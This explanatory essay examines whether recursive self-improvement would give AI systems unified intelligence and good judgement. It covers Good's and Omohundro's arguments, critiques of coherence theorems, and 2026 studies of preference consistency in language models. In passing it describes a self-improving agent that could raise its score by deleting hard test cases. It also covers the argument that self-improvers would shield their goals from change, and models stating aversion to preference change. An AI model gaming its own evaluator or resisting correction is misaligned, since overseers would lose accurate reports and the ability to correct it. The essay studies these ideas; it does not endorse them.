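# Would recursive self-improvement produce integrated general intelligence and sound judgement?

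## What recursive self-improvement, integration and evaluative judgement mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which the improvements an AI system retains help it make further improvements, ideally by improving the procedure that produces them. Researchers have discussed it since the late 1950s, mainly as a possible route to machines far more capable than people. The original argument for self-improvement concerns only how capable such a system would become. It doesn't cover whether the system would become a single general mind rather than a collection of uneven skills, or whether it would get better at judging what is worth doing.

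### Good's argument

That argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

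This reasoning depends on only one skill, designing machines. A machine that was better than people at machine design and at nothing else would start the same chain. Good's machine is skilled at everything because he defined it that way, and the explosion itself does not broaden its abilities. The chain also requires each increase in intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a review of the later literature, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes this premise from the philosopher David Chalmers. If the returns shrink, the chain can gradually stop.

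Good treated unity and aims as separate matters. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, so that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might have insuperable problems of organisation and be "mentally unbalanced", though he preferred other explanations for the human evidence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the "important thing" would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He made a similar point in the 1966 paper, where the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the passage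 almost always omit that condition. In both papers, someone has to make sure the machine has the right aims, because greater intelligence does not determine them.

### One turn of the loop

Good left the mechanism open. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, note that his idea had no mathematical or algorithmic framework. Present-day systems do have a mechanism, and a coding agent that rewrites itself is a convenient example. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that supplies its context, tools, memory and control loop. Suppose the agent may edit its own harness, and suppose its developers have given it a hundred software bugs to practise on. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

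1. The improver, here the agent itself, proposes a change, such as a standing instruction to read the failing test before touching any code.
2. The changed agent tries to fix the hundred bugs.
3. The evaluator, here a simple count of the bugs fixed, compares the result with the old version's.
4. If the count has gone up, the change stays and the next turn starts from the new version. If not, the old version comes back.

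Let *s* be the present system, *I* the improver and *E* the evaluator. The candidate is *c* = *I*(*s*), and the next system is *c* if *E*(*c*) > *E*(*s*), and *s* otherwise. This rule alone does not improve *I* or *E*. The process becomes recursive when *I* is part of *s*, because an accepted change may then also alter how the system produces its next candidate.

Accounts of "self-improving AI" often blur what it is that changes. There are four candidates:

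- The current answer. The agent writes twenty patches for one bug and submits the best. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this test-time scaling, and it typically leaves no lasting change once the answer is out. Tomorrow's agent is the same as today's.
- Retained state. The agent saves a note to its memory, rewrites a prompt, adds a tool, or trains its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Ren and colleagues treat changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the harness (they say "scaffold") as faster and easier to undo.
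- The improver. The agent rewrites the part of itself that thinks up changes.
- The evaluator. The agent rewrites the test, or the rule for deciding which changes stay.

Yampolskiy calls self-improvement "recursive" only when the system also "gets better at getting better". Engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. Even recursive improvement does not guarantee a runaway. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs is run on its own code. The first pass might yield a 20% speedup and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is no further gain.

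The evaluator poses a different, long-standing problem. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could modify its own rules of thumb for solving problems, so its improver did change. But according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. A system that did this job itself could raise its average score by deleting the hard bugs from the test set instead of learning to fix them. In 1962, Good asked under what circumstances a machine should reinforce itself. For a machine that sorts objects into classes, he suggested checking whether the members of each class also resemble one another in properties the machine had not used to sort them. Modern researchers follow a similar principle when they test a system on held-out tasks, which were not used to choose among its versions.

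### Three senses of integration

Integration is the degree to which a system's skills, knowledge and preferences work as a whole. People use the word, or related words like "general" and "unified", for at least three properties.

Architectural integration is the most literal kind. If the coding agent reorganises itself into a planner, a debugger and a reviewer, each a separate model with its own prompt, it becomes less integrated in this sense, unless the links between the three are tight enough for Good's "matter of definition" to apply. It may well fix more bugs, though.

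Transfer is improvement on kinds of task that were not used to produce the improvement. If the hundred practice bugs are all in Python, the instruction to read the failing test first would probably help with other programming languages too, and perhaps with debugging a spreadsheet, but a list of the most common mistakes in one Python library would not. Both changes could add five points to the score, so an evaluator that uses only the score cannot tell which one transfers. A change can also make the system worse on tasks the evaluator does not test. Yampolskiy observes that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement. None of this depends on architecture, because a single network may have learned only Python tricks, while a separate planner, debugger and reviewer may together handle a language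 they have never practised on.

Coherence is consistency of preferences or behaviour. The agent would lack it if, offered patches in pairs, it chose a short patch over a fast one, the fast one over a readable one, and the readable one over the short one, because no ranking of the three fits those choices. It could still fix more bugs every week, in every language, provided those choices seldom came up together in its work. Conversely, an agent that ranks all patches by the number of tests they pass has perfectly consistent preferences but may be useless at anything except passing tests.

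### Three senses of evaluative judgement

Evaluative judgement is the ability to tell better from worse, and here too it matters what the system is judging.

Evaluative judgement may mean a system's ability to judge changes to itself. A coding agent with this ability can tell which edits to its harness will make it a better programmer, including edits whose benefit a test misses. Self-improvement can proceed without this ability. An agent could propose random edits and use a fixed test to reject the bad ones, much as natural selection does. Its score would rise, but all the judgement would come from the people who wrote the test.

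Evaluative judgement may also mean judging plans and ideas, such as which bug is worth a week's work, which approach won't work, and which result to distrust. Researchers often call this taste. An agent that has run thousands of scored trials could forecast the effects of its own edits very accurately and still choose worthless projects, because it may take months to learn whether a project was worth starting.

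Judgement of goals concerns whether something is worth doing. An agent asked for software to defraud pensioners might plan the work brilliantly and choose the self-edits that speed it up, while another might rightly refuse but have no idea how to improve its own harness. The first agent is unsurprising under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Making its preferences consistent would not fix its judgement of goals, because an agent can pursue fraud consistently.

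These cases show only that a system can have some of these properties without the others. The properties might still tend to develop together in practice, for instance because the easiest way to get very good at one is to acquire the others. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about real systems.

### How far the loop had closed by late 2026

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says, "We are not there yet." In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also put his company "pretty far from the end state", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He described loops in which agents and researchers build models together.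 In Yampolskiy's terms, this is indirect self-improvement, with people still involved.

The most careful measurement is in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report by Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, on the model of that name. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed human edits. People also remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. DeepMind also tracks an index of 92 tests, which rose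 by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and 0.118 afterwards. That is about 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The finding of no acceleration is based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, so it cannot exclude a modest speed-up.

The tone had changed six weeks later, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of DeepMind in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he credited it with both faster development and better performance. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026),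 models in parts of the research pipeline test hypotheses, train trial models and assess the results by themselves, and agents directly control a share of the computing power set aside for Gemini. However, no automatic process yet produces the next Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu said that human oversight would stay.

His remark and the October report can both be right. AI help may account for a good part of each month's progress without speeding progress up, if it mostly replaces work that people would have done or if the remaining problems are getting harder. He was also speaking after four Gemini 4 releases, while the report's coding figures end in September. But neither news account reports him giving a figure for the effect, and he was speaking for a company with models to sell. The October measurements are therefore the better guide to the pace of progress.

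OpenAI may have gone further on one stage of the work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously" carried out the post-training of another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. People still had to supervise much of the rest of the work.

Anthropic's figures are more useful for showing which parts of the loop AI has taken over. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The company also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved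 roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. People have fixed both the goal and the evaluator in this test, so it measures only the improver.

Claude agents had more freedom in a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment and closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

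Anthropic tested models' judgement of plans on 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

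Anthropic suspects that models will eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It also allows that more computing power and data might not give them the judgement of a great researcher. Even then, it argues, progress would keep accelerating, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. The weak point in that argument is that people would still have to evaluate Claude's work, and Anthropic's staff already produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

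## The argument that self-improvement turns any system into a consistent rational agent

Of the three senses of integration, coherence is the one with a general argument behind it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on economics. An agent of this kind has a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. It also has a single set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. It keeps the two separate and always takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

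EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *u*(*o*) is the utility of an outcome *o*, *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and the sum is over all outcomes. Suppose the coding agent's utility is the number of bugs it fixes. A patch that is certain to fix six bugs has an expected utility of 6. A rewrite with an even chance of fixing fourteen bugs or none has an expected utility of 7, so the agent chooses the rewrite.

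### From waste to consistency

Omohundro explained his reasoning most plainly in the talk that went with the paper, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He meant it to apply to neural networks, theorem-provers and evolved programs alike:

1. Everything a system does takes space, time, matter or free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). More of these resources help with almost any goal.
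2. In some situations, inconsistent preferences or beliefs lead a system to use up resources for no benefit by its own standards. Omohundro calls such a weakness a vulnerability.
3. A self-improving system understands its own behaviour, so it can look for these situations in advance and rewrite itself to avoid the loss.
4. A system with no vulnerabilities left must act as an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro presents this step as a theorem.

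Omohundro argued that self-improving systems differ from evolved ones because they look ahead. When he was young, a male bird mistook its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this habit if the species lived among shiny bumpers, because the birds that ignored them would leave more offspring. But it does not remove faults that have not yet done any harm. A self-improving system, he argued, would consider every situation it might face and remove the faults it found.

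By this standard, the coding agent that keeps whichever edits fix more of its hundred practice bugs is closer to evolution than to Omohundro's self-improver, because its evaluator detects only faults that lower the score on those bugs. The argument therefore applies to systems that can reason about their own design, and much less to systems that just keep what scores well.

### How a circular preference costs thirty units

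Circular preferences are the simplest vulnerability. Suppose an agent has option A and 30 units of money. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay 1 unit each time to switch to the option it prefers. Going from A to B to C and back to A costs 3 units, so after ten circuits the agent has option A again and no money, even though every switch was an improvement according to its preferences. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Omohundro's example is an agent that burns fuel driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back, because it always prefers the next city.

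An agent that foresaw this could prevent the cycle by giving up any one of the three preferences. Without the preference for A over C, it would stop at C with 28 units. Without the preference for C over B, it would stop at B with 29, and without the preference for B over A, it would stay at A with all 30. An agent that starts with A keeps the most units by making the last change, but one that starts with B would keep the most by giving up the preference for C over B. All three changes make the agent consistent, so consistency alone cannot determine which of them leaves it with the best preferences.

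In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will be driven to express their goals as explicit utility functions, which he expected to solve the problem. He had said in a November 2007 talk that systems would do this because the change requires few resources and makes circular preferences impossible. A utility function gives every option a number, so if B scores higher than A and C scores higher than B, A cannot score higher than C.

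Beliefs can be inconsistent too. An agent might give a horse a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. It will then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the horse wins, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it loses. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 to get $1. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove the beliefs that allow it.

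### Balancing the parts

Omohundro also proposed a "resource balance principle" for dividing limited resources among the parts of a system. The best division is the one at which a little more of a resource would be equally useful in any part. For example, if a body has a fixed space for the heart and lungs, and a little more space would help the body more in the heart than in the lungs, the heart should grow at the lungs' expense. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to apply this principle early on to its hardware, code and memory.

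Suppose the coding agent has room for 100 pages of text, which it can divide between notes on old bugs and a programming manual. With *n* pages of notes and *m* pages of manual, it fixes 6√*n* + 8√*m* bugs. An equal split fixes about 99. The best split, 36 pages of notes and 64 of manual, fixes 100. An extra page of either would then add about half a bug, so the agent gains nothing by trading one for the other. Omohundro thought that, for the same reason, a system would store in full a lesson about tigers that might one day save its life, and compress or forget experiences that would never help it again.

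The principle integrates a system in one respect, because every part gets resources by the same measure. But the parts remain separate, as the heart and lungs do in a body. A coding agent, for example, could balance its resources perfectly among a separate planner, debugger and reviewer. Yampolskiy thinks that optimisation of this kind can improve performance but is unlikely to make the overall algorithm fundamentally more capable.

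### Preferences with gaps

The weakest step in Omohundro's argument is the theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), went through the results that writers on AI safety usually cite and found that none of them proves what the argument needs. The best known is the expected-utility theorem of von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. By this theorem, an agent's preferences fit a utility function exactly when they meet four conditions:

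- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble on B, where both gambles otherwise give the same third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

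The theorem is not about wasted resources. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity in his paper.

In his November 2007 talk, Omohundro did acknowledge that all outcomes must be comparable. He thought this reasonable because a system may have to choose between any two of them. Thornley answers that an agent can choose between two options even when it neither prefers one nor is indifferent, a state he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar.

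Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe gaps in people's preferences as ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to deal with them. Yet *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare answers for AI training generally have to pick one, and cannot reply that the two are incomparable. Training could therefore give a model preferences that look complete, without any self-improvement.

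An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose A is an option that comes with 30 units of money, A-minus is the same option with 29 units, and B is something quite different. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. Someone offers to exchange A for B, and then B for A-minus. The agent has no objection to either exchange, but if it accepts both, it loses one unit and gains nothing.

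But it doesn't have to accept both. Thornley proposes a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. If the agent gives up A for B, it then refuses A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. It therefore ends with A or B. Following the policy doesn't require the agent to act against a preference, since it never preferred A-minus to B.

No utility function can describe this agent. The natural way to represent a lack of preference is to give both options the same number. A and A-minus would then both have the same number as B, and so the same number as each other, but the agent prefers A. The example shows that an agent can avoid sure loss without having a single utility function. To do so, the agent must remember that it once had A. A system that loses its memory between offers could still end up with A-minus.

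### Whether a self-improver would close the gaps

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier described such agents as committees. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto, can represent any preferences that contain no cycles and cover finitely many options. His main real-world example is a financial market. Each trader may have a utility function, but the market as a whole generally has none, because its final holdings depend on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders. If self-improvement led to agents like this, a system could stop wasting resources without becoming a single agent in Omohundro's sense. The committee only describes the system's behaviour, however, so the system need not contain separate members.

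Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would have a reason to act as one. In their example, John and David share a pizza and may exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. They score three of the toppings like this:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
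| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Pepperoni is therefore A, mushroom is A-minus and anchovy is B. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. John vetoes the swap. If the next offer is pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, they have no anchovy to trade and are stuck with mushroom.

They can do better by signing a contract beforehand. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, a complete ranking. If the move from anchovy to pepperoni would happen twice as often as the other, David would lose too much anchovy, so a coin toss at the signing can decide whether the contract binds him. On average they have anchovy as often as before, but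 pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this sort are unstable, because the system has an incentive to complete them by contract or self-modification.

The authors openly acknowledge the argument's weaknesses. John and David look far enough ahead to sign a contract, but they ignore the future when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find a contract that appeals to both. The authors say this odd mixture of foresight and short-sightedness makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the agent's preferences in advance. That could also apply to a self-improving system, since it designs its own later versions.

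But a system with that much foresight could give its later version foresight as well. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) analyses an agent that compares whole plans and never follows one that was worse than another plan available to it earlier. It proves that such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. If John and David planned this way and knew that the pepperoni offer was coming, they would accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni. They would gain what the contract offers while still having no general preference between anchovy and the other two.

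Petersen also considers whether the gaps in such an agent's preferences would close anyway as it made more choices. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. For agents that meet options they had never thought of, he proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete their preferences can become, so some gaps remain however many choices they make.

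Petersen's result counters the claim that gaps inevitably cause losses, but a self-improver might still have reasons to close them. Comparing two numbers takes less computation than planning ahead and remembering every rejected option. The agent also has little reason to protect a gap. If it acquires a preference for A over B, it will choose A, which it never thought worse than B. Gaps could therefore disappear by accident or because closing them is convenient. These reasons are weaker than Omohundro's, and they don't determine which ranking the agent ends up with, because another contract between John and David could have produced a different one.

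### The price of consistency

Even removing real inconsistencies may not be worth the trouble. The philosopher Adam Bales makes this case in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris summarised for the Global Priorities Institute. An inconsistency does no harm unless a situation arises that exposes it. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. One director may rank three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Yet companies survive in competitive markets. Consistent preferences also don't protect against a trader who knows more about the stock market.

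Consistency also has drawbacks. Harris reports Bales's point that avoiding exploitation in a sufficiently general way is computationally intractable, so no realistic amount of computing would be enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that an agent could be consistent by giving up on doing even approximately well by its original utility function. Bales describes a related problem for an agent with circular preferences. If its successor ranks C above A, the successor will pay to exchange A for C, even though the original agent preferred A to C.

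Omohundro's own resource balance principle supports the objection. A self-improver should search for inconsistencies only until its time and computing power would be more useful elsewhere. It would remove the ones that seriously hindered its goals, or soon might, and leave many others in place. Omohundro accepted in his talks that computing limits would keep real systems from full rationality. His argument therefore supports only a pressure towards consistency in situations where inconsistency would seriously hinder the system, and the strength of that pressure in practice has to be measured.

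Some violations of the four conditions never lead to a sure loss. Harris describes an agent that breaks the continuity condition by paying a fixed price for a chance of something better, however small the chance is. This may be unwise, but the agent could still win, so nobody can guarantee that it loses. The pressure to avoid sure losses therefore doesn't push the agent towards continuity.

### Convergence on one program

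Yampolskiy made a bolder claim in 2015, which he calls RSI Convergence Theory (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He argued that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence end up with the same software architecture, whatever their starting point. That architecture would be a practical version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes perfectly rational decisions but needs infinite computing power.

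If intelligence has an upper limit, different systems would reach it by different routes, then shorten their code to run faster until each arrived at the shortest program with maximum ability. Yampolskiy presents this as a hypothesis from a thought experiment and says the systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, or if several equally short programs have maximum ability. They also won't converge if they are not general intelligences and have adapted to different environments.

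That last exception matters most here, because the question is whether self-improvement produces a general intelligence. The theory predicts the final form of a system assumed to be general already, and gives no reason why a narrow system should become general. It is also doubtful that improving speed leads to shorter programs. A very short program can find a password by trying every combination of characters, but a much longer one that stores likely passwords may find it far sooner. Systems that improved themselves for speed might therefore keep long programs full of special methods, which could differ from one system to another.

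Yampolskiy also thinks that convergence would imply a "singleton", a single agent in control of everything. But a shared architecture doesn't imply a single agent, because in Omohundro's framework two systems can have identical designs and different utility functions, just as two copies of a trading program can compete for different owners.

### What consistency leaves open

Omohundro's argument, if it fully succeeded, would show that a self-improver's choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. Many designs could produce this behaviour, including a single large network or dozens of specialised programs that all use the same ranking of outcomes. Omohundro does predict one internal component, a separate and explicit utility function, but this leaves the rest of the design open.

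Without further assumptions, the claim about behaviour is also very weak. Bales points out that anything an agent does fits some utility function. The driver who circles between three cities counts as a perfect maximiser if the utility function assigns a high value to being in each city when the driver arrives. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires specifying which outcomes it cares about, and the consistency argument doesn't supply this.

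The argument also leaves open whether the agent's goals are worth pursuing. Omohundro applied it to agents that want money, world peace or victories at chess, and expected all of them to become more rational in the same way. He did not expect self-improvement to correct a bad goal. He thought almost any such system would protect its utility function from change, because a version of itself with different goals would be worse at achieving its current ones. He therefore described the utility function as people's only way to influence what these systems do in the long run, and urged people to choose it at the start, warning that the systems would otherwise choose it for themselves.

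## Whether more capable models are more consistent

Omohundro's prediction is hard to test because it is about systems that rewrite themselves. It is easier to test whether today's more capable language models are also more consistent. Researchers have reached different answers since 2025, mostly because they measured different kinds of consistency. In their studies, a model "prefers" whatever it tends to choose, whether or not it has desires.

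### Circular preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) looked directly for preference cycles. The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because the order can affect the answer.

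They then drew sets of three outcomes at random and counted the cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets. The rate fell sharply as scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went up.

A model with few cycles should have something close to a single ranking, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's choices. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so in this version each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

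P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The fitted functions also predicted choices that the researchers had held back, and they did so more accurately for larger models.

Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The value they put on a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They were more averse to outcomes in which their own preferences changed, as Omohundro would have expected, though this was a stated preference, not an attempt to resist change.

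Models' choices about time, however, became less consistent as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted the larger models' choices better than it fitted the smaller ones', and an exponential curve fitted them worse. An agent that discounts hyperbolically may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, then change its mind a year later, when the $1,000 is available at once. An exponential discounter never reverses its choice like this. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the larger models may just be better at imitating human choices.

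The design also cannot detect the preferential gaps that Thornley described, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to express one. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model may answer decisively only because it has to answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which other researchers added a neutral option to forced choices of this kind, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it every time. Some of the fitted rankings may therefore reflect weak cues, such as the associations of a country's name, that determine the answer when the model has no real preference.

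Cycles have remained rare in later studies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on the transitivity of their economic choices. The scores ran from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B was 93.6%, so even a fairly small model now comes close to the average.

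Random error alone doesn't explain the cycles that do occur. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. If a model with a single ranking and some random noise picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for any single noisy ranking to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

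A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. Like Wentworth's committees, such a mixture describes only the model's behaviour. The number of rankings needed depended on the subject. One was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B in the car dilemmas, but its judgements of jokes required about three. A model can therefore be consistent on one subject but not on another, which an average over subjects hides.

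### Preferences that should extend to new cases

A fitted utility function describes choices among a fixed set of outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences still make sense when the outcomes change a little. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder might run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. They removed ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100.

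They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times each. A model that prefers a moderate recession to some other misfortune should also prefer a mild recession to it, so the rate at which the ladder wins should never fall as the rungs improve. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass this test. If the fifth is 0.48 instead, the whole curve fails. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that passed. Ajayi and colleagues tested several models both with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers:

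| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score at every size of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The smallest GPT-5.4 with reasoning beat the largest without it, but the middle-sized model beat the largest both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 scored with it.

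When Ajayi and colleagues compared the rungs of a ladder with one another, the models they tested this way chose the better rung at least 90% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so about 99% of the time. Confusion about which rung is better therefore doesn't explain the failures. The inconsistency appears only when rungs are compared with an unrelated statement. For example, a model may choose a mild recession over a moderate one and a moderate recession over a flood, yet choose the flood over the mild recession.

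The scores need careful interpretation. One small dip fails a curve, even though most curves rose fairly smoothly overall, while a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6, which wrote the ladders, scored highest with reasoning, but its choices showed a significant upward trend in only 58.0% of comparisons, against 86.1% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Part of Opus's score may therefore come from comparisons in which the rung made no difference to its choice. That can be sensible if the other statement is far better or far worse than every rung, but it is not evidence of finely ordered preferences.

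The study provides stronger evidence against a simple rule that bigger models are more consistent than for any particular ranking of models. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may itself make the small model more consistent. Training clearly matters in some way. GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1% before the post-training that turned it into an assistant, although the researchers scored that version from its probabilities instead of its answers, which makes small dips more likely.

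### Choices that models have to carry out

In both of these studies, the models chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, mostly taken from Quora, and had to answer the one it picked. In another, it saw 720 pairs of professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and had to start on the one it picked.

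On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between the cycle rate and a general capability index was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' result and extends it to choices that affect what the model does next.

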